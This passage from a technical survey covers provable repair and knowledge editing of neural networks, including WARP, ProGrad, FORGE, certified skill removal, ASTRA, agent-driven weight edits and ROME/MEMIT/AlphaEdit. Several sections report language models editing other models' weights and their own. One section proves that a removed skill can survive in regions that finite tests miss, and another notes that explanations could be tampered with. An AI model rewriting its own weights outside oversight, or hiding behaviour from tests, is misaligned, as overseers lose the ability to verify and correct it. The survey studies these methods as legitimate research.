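| BERT, sentiment | 98.0 / 60.0 | 93.8 / 56.7 | 92.7 / 64.7 |
| DistilBERT, inference | 97.0 / 32.3 | 80.8 / 36.3 | 83.8 / 44.1 |
| BERT, inference | 99.0 / 40.6 | 87.4 / 40.1 | 86.2 / 47.9 |

WARP did best on unseen altered sentences but broke 7% to 16% of the ordinary answers. These losses exclude any damage from a short preliminary fine-tuning step, because the researchers chose the test inputs after that step. On the inference task, both of WARP's scores on altered sentences are below the 50% expected from guessing between two answers.

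One experiment suggests that some of the improvement comes simply from changing many answers, since the model was wrong on most of the altered sentences before the repair. When the repair was given no sentences to preserve, DistilBERT's accuracy on ordinary sentences fell from 100% to 0.8%. Because there are only two classes, the repair must have reversed almost every answer, which corrects a list made up entirely of errors. Accuracy on unseen altered sentences rose from 20.9% to 79.5%, close to the 79.1% that reversing every answer would have produced.

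Preserved sentences reduce this tendency. With 2,400 of them instead of 800, DistilBERT kept 95.8% of its ordinary answers and got 64.3% of the altered sentences right. Both results are better than those from fine-tuning all layers, though with three times as many preserved sentences.

### Constraining a model's gradients

The last layer can also satisfy a different kind of specification, one that constrains how a network's output responds to its input. *Provable Gradient Editing of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao and Thakur, 2025) presents ProGrad, which requires the gradient ∂N/∂x to satisfy given linear inequalities for each input x on a list.

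In the network N(x) = w₂ · ReLU(w₁x + b), the gradient with respect to x is w₂w₁ while the unit is on, which is linear in w₁ if w₂ stays fixed. ProGrad therefore treats the weights of one layer as unknown and uses APRNN's activation conditions to keep each later unit on or off, which gives a linear program. In language models, Tao and Thakur changed only the output layer. No unit follows it, so they needed no activation conditions.

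They used ProGrad to correct a small model's explanations. Integrated gradients, a standard explanation method, scores each word's contribution to an answer by averaging the gradient along a path from a blank input to the real one. They collected sentences whose sentiment the small model misclassified but a larger model of the same family classified correctly. They then required the small model's rescaled word scores to match the larger model's to within 0.05 for 100 sentences, or 0.1 for 200.

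| Model | Sentences | Constraints met before → after | Accuracy before → after | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 100 | 25.5% → 100% | 60.6% → 60.7% | 9 min |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 200 | 38.2% → 100% | 60.6% → 59.6% | 10 min |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100 | 26.6% → 100% | 85.9% → 88.2% | 28 min |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 200 | 35.7% → 100% | 85.9% → 88.1% | 32 min |

Two common fine-tuning methods met at most 67% of the constraints. They did much worse than the competing method because they train a model's answers and not its gradients.

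The guarantee covers only the listed sentences. To measure generalisation, Tao and Thakur repaired an image classifier, ResNet152, on 1,000 pictures and tested it on 4,000 similar ones. The share of constraints met on the test pictures rose from 33% to 42%, although the test allowed twice the error.

It is also unclear how useful a corrected explanation is. The specification doesn't constrain the answer, and Llama's accuracy hardly changed. The small model's word scores now resemble the larger model's, but the layers that process the sentence work exactly as before, so the small model hasn't learned to process text as the larger one does. Tao and Thakur warn that somebody could misuse ProGrad to tamper with a network's interpretation.

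### FORGE and the text a model writes

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and many continuations of a prompt are acceptable. Knowing that a continuation is toxic therefore doesn't give a solver an inequality to work with. *FORGE* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, October 2026), from the group that developed WARP, proposes a way to derive such an inequality. The model continues a prompt by greedy decoding, which always picks the highest-scoring token, while a classifier rates the text so far for toxicity from 0 to 1.

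When the rating first exceeds 0.1, FORGE removes each of the last five tokens in turn to find the one that contributes most to it. It then tries the model's 30 highest-scoring candidates in that place and uses the classifier to sort them into toxic and acceptable ones. The highest-scoring acceptable candidate, j, becomes the target, and the few highest-scoring toxic ones become the tokens to suppress. The repair must satisfy

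(w_j − w_t) · h ≥ 0.1 for every suppressed token t,

where h is the hidden state at that place and each w is a token's row of weights in the output layer.

A quadratic program adapted from WARP finds the smallest change to the output layer that satisfies these inequalities. Further inequalities protect the model's choices earlier in the same text, in previously repaired texts and in 50 neutral prompts on subjects such as weather and geography. The inequalities are exact, unlike WARP's, because no activation function follows the output layer. FORGE then regenerates the whole text and undoes the change if the toxicity rating has risen by more than 0.02.

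Hsu and colleagues also ran the procedure with an editor based on AlphaEdit, a knowledge editor that protects existing behaviour by avoiding the directions that ordinary text uses most. This editor changes the middle layers and gives no guarantee for individual tokens. They tested both editors on five models with 1,886 new prompts that mention gender or sex. They measured bias by comparing each group's average toxicity with the overall average and adding up the differences. Each cell gives the reduction in bias, the reduction in toxicity and the rise in perplexity, in per cent.

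| | Quadratic program | AlphaEdit-style editor | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 72.3 / 70.9 / 7.4 | 94.1 / 91.4 / 3.1 | 76.8 / 67.8 / 26.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 79.0 / 75.5 / 6.9 | 77.5 / 71.6 / 0.4 | 58.1 / 46.7 / 108.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 87.9 / 90.1 / 6.3 | 77.8 / 70.5 / 0.1 | 56.8 / 58.5 / 20.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 80.0 / 87.3 / 20.4 | 99.5 / 88.0 / 20.0 | −7.3 / 32.4 / 69.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 70.4 / 75.9 / 11.9 | 98.7 / 93.7 / 10.5 | 20.7 / 18.8 / 187.6 |

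The AlphaEdit-style editor, which has no per-token guarantee, reduced bias more than the quadratic program on three models and less on two, though the difference on Qwen2.5-1.5B is tiny. It also did less damage to perplexity on every model, even though it changed the layers it edited by a larger percentage than the quadratic program changed the output layer. Here too, the size of a weight change was a poor guide to its effects.

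Hsu and colleagues suggest that the better choice depends on where in the model toxicity arises. They switched off parts of two models, one layer at a time. In Llama-3.2-1B, the layer that mattered most was two-thirds of the way up, at the edge of the range that the AlphaEdit-style editor changes. In Qwen2.5-3B, it was close to the output layer. This fits the results, but the evidence is limited because they tested only two models.

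Fine-tuning all layers cut bias by 84% to 97% but badly degraded the models, raising perplexity at least fivefold, partly because training ran too long. When GPT-2's training was stopped early to protect its perplexity, bias fell by 82.6% and perplexity rose by 22.9%. This reduced bias more than the quadratic program did, but raised perplexity about three times as much.

### What FORGE certifies

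FORGE's certificate for the quadratic program is exact, but it guarantees only that one acceptable token ranks above a few toxic ones. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so another token could still rank first, which is why FORGE generates the text again. The certificate also assumes that the output layer has its own weights. GPT-2 normally uses the same matrix to read tokens and to score them. Changing that matrix would also change the hidden states, so a repair has to separate the two uses first.

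Greedy decoding matters even more, because many applications instead pick the next token at random, in proportion to the exponential of its score. A repair that exactly meets the certificate, with a lead of 0.1, could then leave the acceptable token only e^0.1 ≈ 1.11 times as likely as the toxic one.

Everything else depends on the toxicity classifier, a public model called Detoxify. It both guides the repair and measures the result, so a repair that exploits its blind spots would look like a success. The check after each change doesn't guarantee that the final text is below the threshold, because it allows the toxicity score to rise by up to 0.02 per step, and FORGE allows up to 15 steps per prompt. In practice, nine of GPT-2's 42 training prompts needed a repair, and all nine ended below the threshold after a total of 16 changes. FORGE undid one other change.

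Repairing the model on nine prompts reduced bias by 72% on 1,886 others, probably because a change to the output layer affects a token's score in every context. This generalisation is useful, but it was measured rather than guaranteed, since the certificates cover only the nine repaired prompts.

### Proving what an edit removed

Uddin, Mazumder and Mridha (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Edits*, asked for a stronger guarantee, that an edit removes one skill and preserves another on every input in a region. Their paper also appeared in October 2026. The networks in it have a separate output for each skill, and a positive value means that the skill is active. If g is the edited network, removing skill A from a region R means

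g_A(x) ≤ 0 for every x in R.

The edit might switch off a few neurons or set some weights to zero. Researchers choose the edit before proving its effect, so no solver searches for new weights.

They also prove that testing can't replace such a proof. For any finite set of tests, some edited network passes them all and provably preserves skill B, but still has skill A somewhere in the region. The part of the region where skill A survives can be arbitrarily small.

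The construction uses a narrow spike made of three ReLUs. Suppose the tests are at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The function

100 · [ReLU(x − 0.51) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.55) + ReLU(x − 0.59)]

is zero up to 0.51, rises to 4 at 0.55, falls back to zero at 0.59 and stays there. If the edited network outputs this spike minus 2, every test gives −2 and the skill seems to have gone. Between 0.53 and 0.57, however, the output is positive. More tests only force the spike to be narrower.

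No finite deterministic test that uses only a network's inputs and outputs can certify that a skill has been removed, unless it never approves any edited network. This holds even if the test chooses each input based on earlier outputs. Suppose the test approves a network that has really lost the skill. Adding a tall enough spike between the tested points restores the skill without changing any of the tested outputs, so the test must approve the altered network too.

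The theorem doesn't cover random testing or methods that examine the weights. Random testing can also miss a small spike. If the skill survives in a fraction δ of the region, m random tests all miss it with probability at least 1 − mδ. A known limit on how steeply the output can change would rule out narrow spikes, and a fine enough grid of tests would then be sufficient. Lv and colleagues rely on such limits when they check controllers on a grid.

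Such spikes are possible but not necessarily common. Uddin and colleagues searched small trained networks for edits that passed a full grid of tests, 1,000 random tests and the checks on skill B, but left skill A intact somewhere in the input space. They found none among 160 networks with two or three inputs, and three among 160 with four or five. In those three, two million random inputs did not trigger the surviving skill, so it probably occupies less than 1.5 millionths of the input space, and whether it matters depends on whether someone is looking for it.

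### How far the proofs reach

For networks made of linear pieces, the researchers used Z3, the SMT solver that NNrepair uses. The largest transformer they could handle has vectors of eight numbers and two attention heads, with a simplified form of attention in place of softmax. They proved removal and preservation for all its possible token sequences. The proofs hold even when each number representing a token shifts by up to about 0.016 for removal and 0.013 for preservation. Skill B tolerated shifts of 0.034 before the edit, so the edit preserved it but made it more fragile.

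For a standard two-layer transformer with softmax, normalisation and vectors of 64 numbers, the proofs use bound propagation instead. The proof of removal holds for shifts of up to 0.0091, and an attack first restored the removed skill at 0.03. For the two claims about the preserved skill, the proofs hold up to 0.0079 and 0.0098, and attacks succeeded at 0.05 and 0.1 respectively. In each case, the true limit lies between the proven bound and the shift at which the attack succeeded.

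These regions are tiny compared with changes in wording. Replacing one token with its nearest neighbour moves the model's input by 2.94, about 324 times the radius of the removal proof. The proof therefore covers small numerical changes to a sentence's input values, but not a change of wording.

The skills were also easy to define, such as detecting whether a text contains more opening than closing quotation marks. A computer can check this by a rule for any input, so "removed" has an exact meaning. Uddin and colleagues acknowledge that harmful abilities in real models usually have no such rule. Toxicity has none either, so Hsu and colleagues used a classifier's rating instead.

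## Repairing language models without proofs, 2023 to 2026

Generated code is easier to judge than toxicity because a computer can run it, but it also goes out of date. In an example from *Mind the Gaps* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a new release of a Python library removes the parameter `loop` from the function `wait_for`. A language model trained before the release keeps including the parameter, so the code fails. Every programming tool built on the model has the same error, so Gu and colleagues argue for correcting the model's weights, which would fix all of those tools at once. Supplying the current documentation with each request would leave the model unchanged.

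The same four researchers have built three tools for repairing language models: MINT in 2023, STAR in 2025 and ASTRA in October 2026. All three change a small number of neurons, and none guarantees that the repaired model is correct.

### What a neuron writes

In the feed-forward network W₂σ(W₁z + b₁) + b₂, each neuron has its own column in W₂. If neuron j has activation kⱼ and column wⱼ, the network adds

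k₁w₁ + k₂w₂ + …

to the hidden state that the layers pass on. Each neuron therefore adds a fixed vector, called its write vector, in an amount that depends on the input. Changing the write vector has no effect on inputs for which the neuron is inactive.

Let c be the output-layer weight row for the correct token minus the row for the token the model produced instead. Leaving aside normalisation and the responses of later layers, a neuron with activation k and write vector w contributes k(c·w) to the correct token's lead. If k = 3 and c·w = 0.5, the neuron contributes 1.5. Changing w so that c·w rises by 1 then raises the lead by 3.

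### MINT and STAR

Gu, Aleti and colleagues (2023), in *Neuron Patching*, introduced MINT, which corrects one wrong token at a time. It ranks neurons by activation times gradient, much as Arachne ranks weights, and simulates a patch to see which neuron would help most. The patch replaces the write vector w with

(w + αs)/(1 + α),

where s points from the produced token towards the correct one and α sets the strength. MINT patches further neurons until the correct token ranks first. If it reaches a fixed limit before that, it restores the old weights and moves on to the next token.

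MINT usually needed only one or two neurons per token. On three coding tasks, it improved the share of answers that exactly matched the reference by 5.7% to 20.8% over the best earlier method for StarCoder2-3B, and by 3.9% to 18.5% for CodeLlama-7B. Exact matching is a crude measure because it marks a correct program as wrong if it is written differently from the reference.

*A Semantic-based Optimization Approach for Repairing LLMs* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents STAR, which corrects many tokens together. STAR first switches off each layer in turn to find which layers affect the loss most. Within those layers, it uses least squares to calculate the weight change that would move the hidden state in the desired direction, then uses the result to guide an optimiser. STAR was 2.2 times as fast as MINT on average, and with CodeLlama-7B it improved exact matches by 4.0% to 12.4% on one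 task.

MINT and STAR use different definitions of a faulty neuron. The MINT paper distinguishes neurons that cause a failure from neurons that can solve it, and patches the second group. In program repair, the paper notes, the line that causes a bug is also the line to change. STAR looks for "buggy neurons" that both cause a failure and can solve it. With ASTRA, the researchers measured how much the two groups overlap.

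### How ASTRA calculates a joint patch

ASTRA starts from a prompt that describes the new interface and a reference answer that uses it. It then proceeds in four steps:

1. It runs the model on the prompt followed by the reference answer, and checks at each position how far the correct token leads its strongest competitor. A token fails if its lead is below 5, and the shortfall is its deficit. ASTRA does this for four wordings of the same prompt.
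2. It scores each neuron by adding up |k(c·w)/s| over all failing tokens, where s is the number by which the final normalisation divides the hidden state. It keeps the quarter of the layers with the highest totals and, within them, about 16 neurons for each token of the answer.
3. It solves the linear system Aλ = γ. Here γ lists the deficits, λ lists the strengths of the corrections, and each entry of A is the effect of one token's correction on another token's lead. The solution determines what to add to each write vector.
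4. It runs the changed model again, because the later layers react to the patch in ways that the linear system ignores. It repeats steps 1 and 3 with the same neurons until no token fails, for at most ten rounds.

The corrections have to be solved together because repairing one token can undo the repair of another. Suppose two tokens each have a deficit of 3, and a correction of strength 1 raises its own token's lead by 1 but lowers the other's by 0.5. A correction of strength 3 repairs the first token but increases the second's deficit to 4.5. Repairing the second then lowers the first token's lead by 2.25, so the first fails again. Solving for both together gives each correction a strength of 6, which raises each lead by 6 − 3 = 3.

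Real repairs involved 85 to 293 failing tokens on average, depending on the model and language. When Gu and colleagues had ASTRA correct these tokens one after another, the share of tasks solved fell by 34.2 percentage points. It fell by 31.4 points when they lowered the required lead from 5 to 1, and by 6.5 points when they used one wording of the prompt instead of four.

If ASTRA's loop ends because no token fails, the model will reproduce the reference answer for all four wordings of the request under greedy decoding, so the result is a point repair. But ASTRA also returns a model after ten rounds even if some tokens still fail, and it gives no guarantee for other wordings.

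### What ASTRA repaired

The researchers tested ASTRA on 622 Python tasks and 708 Rust tasks, each requiring an interface that has changed. For each task, they repaired a fresh copy of the model, then asked it for the program without describing the new interface. The table gives the percentage of tasks for which the program passed all its tests.

| Model and language | Unrepaired | AlphaEdit | STAR | LoRA | ASTRA |
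|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM5-1B, Python | 7.4 | 17.0 | 25.1 | 7.7 | 40.2 |
| MiniCPM5-1B, Rust | 6.2 | 26.4 | 45.2 | 11.6 | 77.1 |
| OpenCoder-8B, Python | 17.4 | 31.2 | 39.7 | 23.5 | 61.9 |
| OpenCoder-8B, Rust | 37.1 | 57.8 | 64.0 | 52.4 | 90.8 |
| OxCoder-9B, Python | 20.3 | 37.1 | 44.1 | 45.2 | 47.3 |
| OxCoder-9B, Rust | 32.5 | 62.9 | 72.5 | 74.3 | 82.8 |

ASTRA averaged 66.7%, compared with 48.4% for STAR, 38.7% for AlphaEdit and 20.1% for the unrepaired models. A repair with ASTRA took 2.7 seconds on average, about half as long as with STAR or AlphaEdit and twice as long as with LoRA.

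The comparison gives ASTRA some advantages. The researchers chose its settings on an eighth of the same tasks and left the other methods at their defaults, although excluding those tasks hardly changes the averages. AlphaEdit has a bigger disadvantage because it was designed to change single facts. It edits layers 4 to 8 and adjusts one position in the text, whereas ASTRA corrects a whole program and never selected a layer in the first 58% of any model.

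The test also doesn't measure whether the repaired model would use the new interface in other programs. That is the purpose of repairing the model, because other tools built on it would need it to do so. The repair prompt contains a rephrased version of the test task, and the reference answer is a working solution to it, so a pass shows only that the model can write that program when asked in different words.

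Side effects were small on the two larger models and larger on MiniCPM5-1B. The researchers repaired each model on one programming problem at a time and compared its predictions on 32 others with the reference solutions. On MiniCPM5-1B, BLEU, a measure of textual similarity, fell by 4.1% with ASTRA, 1.7% with STAR and 10.8% with AlphaEdit. ASTRA changes up to 0.95% of the small model's feed-forward neurons and at most 0.52% of the larger models', which may explain the difference. These figures are for single repairs, and correcting a hundred interfaces in one model could do more damage. Gu and colleagues recommend checking for new errors before accepting a patch.

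### The neurons blamed and the neurons that carry the fix

To check whether the neurons blamed for a failure were also the most useful for repairing it, the researchers solved the equations again with every neuron in the selected layers free to change. They listed the neurons that contributed most to the patch and compared them with an equally long list of the neurons with ASTRA's highest blame scores. They measured overlap as the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on either. It averaged 0.15 to 0.20, so two lists of 100 neurons would share about 26 to 33. The overlap never exceeded 0.29 in any of 1,332 repairs, but the average was still well above the 0.02 or so expected by chance.

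The gap arises because blame depends on what a neuron already writes, while its usefulness for a repair depends mainly on how active it is on the failing tokens and how little it activates elsewhere. For example, if two neurons both have an activation of 3, but one has c·w = 0.5 and the other has c·w = 0, the first contributes 1.5 to the contrast between the tokens and the second contributes nothing. Only the first receives any blame, but because their activations are equal, the same change to either write vector raises the lead by the same amount.

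A fault localisation tool can therefore correctly identify the neurons that cause an error, and those neurons may still be poor ones to change. This is another reason to trust Arachne's comparison with randomly chosen weights more than its planted-fault test.

Blame can still be useful for choosing neurons despite this gap, and ASTRA relies on it. A patch has far more weights to adjust than equations to satisfy, so many different sets of neurons can work. The choice still mattered for some models. With the same solver and the same number of neurons, repairs guided by ASTRA's score solved 61.1% of the Python tasks on OpenCoder-8B, compared with 25.0% and 27.9% for two gradient-based scores. On OxCoder-9B, the three scores did about equally well. The researchers did not compare these results with repairs that use the most useful neurons, so it is unknown how much worse choosing by blame is.

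### An agent that edits weights

In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (November 2026), Takehi, Teoh and colleagues gave a language model the whole job of diagnosis and repair. They asked GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model unrelated to the ASTRA tool, to make a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, better at mathematics. The small model often repeats the same few lines until it runs out of tokens. This happened in 93% of its answers on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and it solved only 7.9%.

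The agent could read the weights, run code and request up to 50 batches of forward passes on practice problems, but it could not use gradients. It found a direction u in the hidden state that was stronger in repetitive text, and traced it to the feed-forward networks in layers 15 and 19. In each layer it changed 64 write vectors by the formula

w → w − 6(u·w)u.

Subtracting (u·w)u six times reverses the vector's component along u and makes it five times as large, so a value of 0.2 becomes −1. Subtracting it once would only have removed the component. Because of the reversal, the neurons that had made repetition more likely now make it less likely. The edit changed 0.016% of the weights and raised accuracy on MATH-500 to 48.1%.

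*Tree-Ising* (Salloum and Ali, 2026) calculates from the published logs that the repair took 158 turns, 89.7 million tokens and 15.6 hours, and cost about $312. Two earlier attempts with fewer forward passes found no working repair and cost another $270.

### What the agent repaired

Most of the evidence indicates that the small model gained 40 points because it learned to end its reasoning, not because it learned mathematics. In *Steering Out of the Loop*, Yang, Wang and Bai (2026) measured an increase in accuracy from 7.6% to 51.7% with the same edit. When they instead left the weights unchanged and switched off the model's thinking mode, in which it reasons at length before answering, accuracy rose to 48.6%, which is 93% of the gain from the edit.

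They also examined the problems on which the unedited model had looped in all four attempts. Changes to how the model generates text, such as a higher temperature or a forced end to its thinking, let the unedited model solve nearly all the problems that the edited one could, and these problems accounted for 97.7% of the edited model's correct answers. A single answer from the edited model was still right 3 to 9 percentage points more often, depending on the test, than one from the unedited model with the best of these changes.

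The benefit also depends on how the model generates text. When *A Bias in Disguise* (2026) tested the edited model with a limit of about 8,000 tokens instead of 32,768 and without the usual repetition penalty, accuracy rose only from 15.6% to 24.0%. Under the same conditions, an edit to the first three layers that the paper found by gradient descent raised accuracy to 48.0%.

In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) repeated the experiment with another agent, Claude Opus 5.5, and reached 58.1% with 50 batches of forward passes. Claude did not change layers 15 and 19. It scaled the final normalisation, which makes the model's choice of tokens more random, and adjusted the scores of the word "Wait" and of the marker that ends the model's thinking. The scaling alone accounted for about a third of the gain. Neither Claude nor GPT-6 Astra could improve Gemma 3 270M, a small model that rarely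 loops.

Three edits in different parts of the network stopped the same loops, so an edit can work somewhere other than where the fault lies. The edits worked because the model already had the ability that the loops hid. A code model that has never seen a new interface lacks the knowledge needed to use it, so the agents' success here is little evidence of whether they could repair such a model.

### The same repair as an optimisation problem

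After the agent published its solution, other researchers found faster ways to calculate it. Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, noticed that the agent had spent about eight hours choosing which weights to change and by how much, which amounts to solving a linear program by trial and error. Solving the program directly took a few minutes at most and changed an eighth as many weights.

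Salloum and Ali's method, Tree-Ising, turns the task into a series of yes-or-no choices. For a change Δ to a layer's output matrix, it minimises

γ(u·Δμ) + average of ‖Δa‖² + λ × (number of changed weights).

The vector μ is the average input to the matrix while the model loops, so the first term rewards edits that push the model away from looping. The second term penalises changes to the output on inputs a from productive text, and the third keeps the edit small. The direction u also includes a component that encourages the model to conclude, which is measured near the end of successful reasoning.

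Each weight may only change sign, be scaled by a factor of two or four, or undergo certain combinations of these. Salloum and Ali pick the most promising option for each weight in advance, so the solver only decides whether to apply it. These choices interact. For example, if two changes each lower the total by 3 but making both adds a penalty of 4, it is better to make only one. The problem splits exactly into 2,048 separate problems, one for each row of the two matrices, with 512 choices in each. Physicists study problems of this form as Ising models. Tree-Ising solves them by simulated annealing, a random search that gradually stops accepting changes that make the result worse.

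In the same test, Tree-Ising's edit reached 54.6% on MATH-500, compared with 51.7% for the agent's. It changed 112,630 weights, while the agent's changed 130,188. One Tree-Ising run took 31 minutes and cost about $0.90, but the researchers acknowledge that the two methods' costs aren't comparable because the agent had to discover the fault. Tree-Ising reused the agent's two layers and made its edit 1.6 times as strong. The researchers never tested an edit of equal strength, so the extra three points may not come from a better choice of weights.

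The discrete search contributed little to accuracy. Without the limits on which weights may change and how, the same objective has an exact solution of the form used by the knowledge editor ROME. On 128 practice problems, this solution scored 57.8% and Tree-Ising 57.0%, a difference well within the margin of error. But the exact solution changes 96% of the weights in the two matrices, so the search's main benefit is a smaller patch. The component that encourages the model to conclude mattered more. Without it, accuracy fell to 43.8%, and more than half of the answers still ran out of tokens.

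A stronger result comes from Qwen3.5-2B, for which no agent had found an edit. The method used the model's activations to select the layers and raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 21.6% to 69.4%. It also made 38 of the 285 previously correct answers wrong. The researchers tested only mathematics, so the effect on other tasks is unknown.

### Repairing damage planted on purpose

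Nobody knows what Qwen's weights would have been without the loops, so in *Can an LLM Repair a Language Model in Weight Space*, Bolla, Upadhayula and colleagues (2026) damaged five small models themselves and compared ways of repairing them. Their main tool removes a chosen direction from selected write vectors, whereas the agent's edit reversed it. Removing the direction can restore behaviour without restoring the weights. For example, if damage turns the vector (1, 2) into (4, 2), removing the horizontal direction gives (0, 2) rather than the original (1, 2).

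When both attention and feed-forward weights were damaged, a language model choosing the edits raised average accuracy on a word-completion task from 24.89% to 71.25%. A fixed script with the same set of edits achieved the same average. In a test with simpler damage to one model, Pythia-70M, the language model reached 65.62%, a fixed rule 66.15% and a blind search 0%. Much of the benefit in these tests came from the mathematical operation rather than the judgement of the agent applying it.

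Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, let Qwen3.5-27B repair a damaged copy of itself. They had overwritten eight rows of one matrix with noise, after which the copy solved none of 200 test problems. The repaired copy solved 33% of them and regained 83% of the original accuracy on image tasks not used in the repair. Models with 2, 4 and 9 billion parameters failed at the same task. The noise was 200 times as large as the normal spread of the weights, so the damaged rows would have been easy to spot by their size. The undamaged model did the editing, so the experiment doesn't show that a faulty model can repair itself.

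The 27-billion-parameter model also edited its own undamaged weights. Its best edit raised accuracy on 490 new mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%, and fewer answers hit the token limit. In five of the first eight sessions that included a final check on reserved problems, it withdrew its edit.

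## How repair and knowledge editing compare in guarantees and scale

The exact solution that Salloum and Ali compared with Tree-Ising has the same form as ROME, a knowledge editor that changes one fact a language model states. Knowledge editing and provable repair are closely related, since both look for the smallest change to a weight matrix that meets certain conditions. Provable repair usually places those conditions on the network's outputs. ROME and its successors instead place them on vectors in the middle of the network, so meeting them doesn't guarantee that the model will give the intended answer.

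### Facts as keys and values

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) describe a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Space Needle", "is located in" and "Seattle". To find where GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) recalls facts, they added noise to the subject's name, which lowered the probability of the right object by 18.6 percentage points on average. They then restored hidden states one at a time to their values without the noise. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Further tests suggested that recall happens in the feed-forward networks of the middle layers.

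ROME therefore edits the second matrix, W, of one such feed-forward network. At the last token of the subject, the list of neuron activations entering W is the key k, and the output Wk is the value. To change a fact, ROME changes W so that the subject's key k\* produces a new value v\*.

### The three editors as smallest changes

Let the columns of K be the keys the model already uses and the columns of V their values. ROME solves

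minimise ‖ŴK − V‖² subject to Ŵk\* = v\*.

The derivation assumes that W already fits the old pairs as well as any matrix can. A change Δ then raises the error on them by exactly ‖ΔK‖², so ROME finds the change that disturbs the layer's outputs on old keys least. This is a convex quadratic program with only equality constraints, and it has a formula for its solution:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where C = KKᵀ and Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*).

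Nobody has a full list of a model's keys, so Meng and colleagues estimate C from Wikipedia text. Sotoudeh and Thakur's linear program instead minimises the change in the weights, regardless of how often the network uses them.

ROME inserts one fact at a time. MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) present in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, inserts thousands together. It adds the errors on the new pairs to the errors on the old ones and minimises the total. If K₁ and V₁ hold the new keys and values and R = V₁ − WK₁ is what the old weights get wrong, then

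Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹.

C₀ is the average of kkᵀ over old keys, multiplied by λ, which is typically 15,000. A larger λ preserves old outputs better but fits new ones less closely. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) describes ROME as treating the new pair as an equality constraint and MEMIT as relaxing this constraint to least squares.

MEMIT also spreads each edit over several layers. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, these are layers 3 to 8. MEMIT computes a target hidden state at layer 8, then edits layer 3 to close a sixth of the gap between the current state and the target. It runs the model again, edits layer 4 to close a fifth of the remaining gap, and continues this way up to layer 8.

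Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, replace the penalty on old keys with a projection. If K₀ holds the keys to protect, they build a matrix P from the directions that no protected key uses, which are the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ with eigenvalue zero. Any change of the form ΔP satisfies ΔPK₀ = 0 and leaves the layer's outputs on the protected keys as they were. AlphaEdit then solves

minimise ‖(W + ΔP)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖ΔP‖² + ‖ΔPKₚ‖²,

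where Kₚ holds the keys of earlier edits. The change it applies is

ΔP = RK₁ᵀP(KₚKₚᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹.

The protection is approximate in practice, although Fang and colleagues describe it as a theoretical guarantee. They treat every eigenvalue below 0.01 as zero, because eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero. They also take K₀ from 100,000 Wikipedia facts, and the proof doesn't cover a key outside the span of those facts' keys.

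### One edit worked by hand

Let W be the 2 × 2 identity matrix, so every key is its own value. The task is to change the value of the key (1, 1) from (1, 1) to (2, 1). Let C be the diagonal matrix with entries 4 and 1, which corresponds to old data containing the key (1, 0) four times and (0, 1) once.

For ROME, C⁻¹k\* is (0.25, 1) and k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\* is 1.25. The old weights miss the target by (1, 0), so Λ = (0.8, 0), and ROME adds (0.2, 0.8) to the first row of W. Most of the change goes to the second weight because fewer old keys use it.

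An edit can instead protect the key (1, 0) exactly, using either an explicit linear constraint or a projection with no penalty on the size of the change. The first weight must then stay fixed while the second makes up the whole difference, so the edit adds (0, 1) to the first row. The table also shows the MEMIT formula for one layer with C₀ = C, and the AlphaEdit formula with only (1, 0) protected.

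| | Added to first row | Value of (1, 1) | Value of (1, 0) | Value of (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | – | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| ROME | (0.2, 0.8) | (2, 1) | (1.2, 0) | (0.8, 1) |
| Exact protection of (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (2, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| MEMIT, one layer | (0.11, 0.44) | (1.56, 1) | (1.11, 0) | (0.44, 1) |
| AlphaEdit, protecting (1, 0) | (0, 0.5) | (1.5, 1) | (1, 0) | (0.5, 1) |

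Exact protection preserves (1, 0) perfectly but disturbs (0, 1) more than ROME does. Weighted by how often each key occurs, the total squared disturbance is 4 × 0.2² + 0.8² = 0.8 for ROME and 1 for exact protection.

Protecting both old keys exactly would make the edit impossible. The key (1, 1) is the sum of (1, 0) and (0, 1), so any matrix that keeps the values of those two keys also keeps the value of (1, 1). A linear programming solver would report that no solution exists. AlphaEdit's actual cut-off of 0.01 would protect both keys, since 4 and 1 are above it, and its formula would return a change of zero without warning.

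The old-key matrix C is very important, but some later descriptions omit it. For example, *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) gives a ROME formula without C. That formula would add (0.5, 0.5) to the first row and change the value of the frequent key (1, 0) by 0.5 instead of 0.2.

A repair program can impose a much weaker requirement than any of these edits. Suppose the two outputs are the scores of two classes, and class 1 must beat class 2 by 0.1 on the input (1, 1), where they are now tied. A linear program that minimizes the largest weight change adds 0.025 to both weights in the first row and subtracts 0.025 from both in the second. If the outputs for (1, 0) must also stay the same, it changes only the second column, adding 0.05 in the first row and subtracting 0.05 in the second. Many output vectors satisfy the inequality, whereas ROME's equation allows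 only one.

That inequality can be written only for the last layer, where the outputs are scores. In a middle layer, the ranking of answers also depends on all the later layers, so no linear inequality on the value can express that ranking. Because ROME edits a middle layer, it has to choose a target vector first.

### From the target value to the answer

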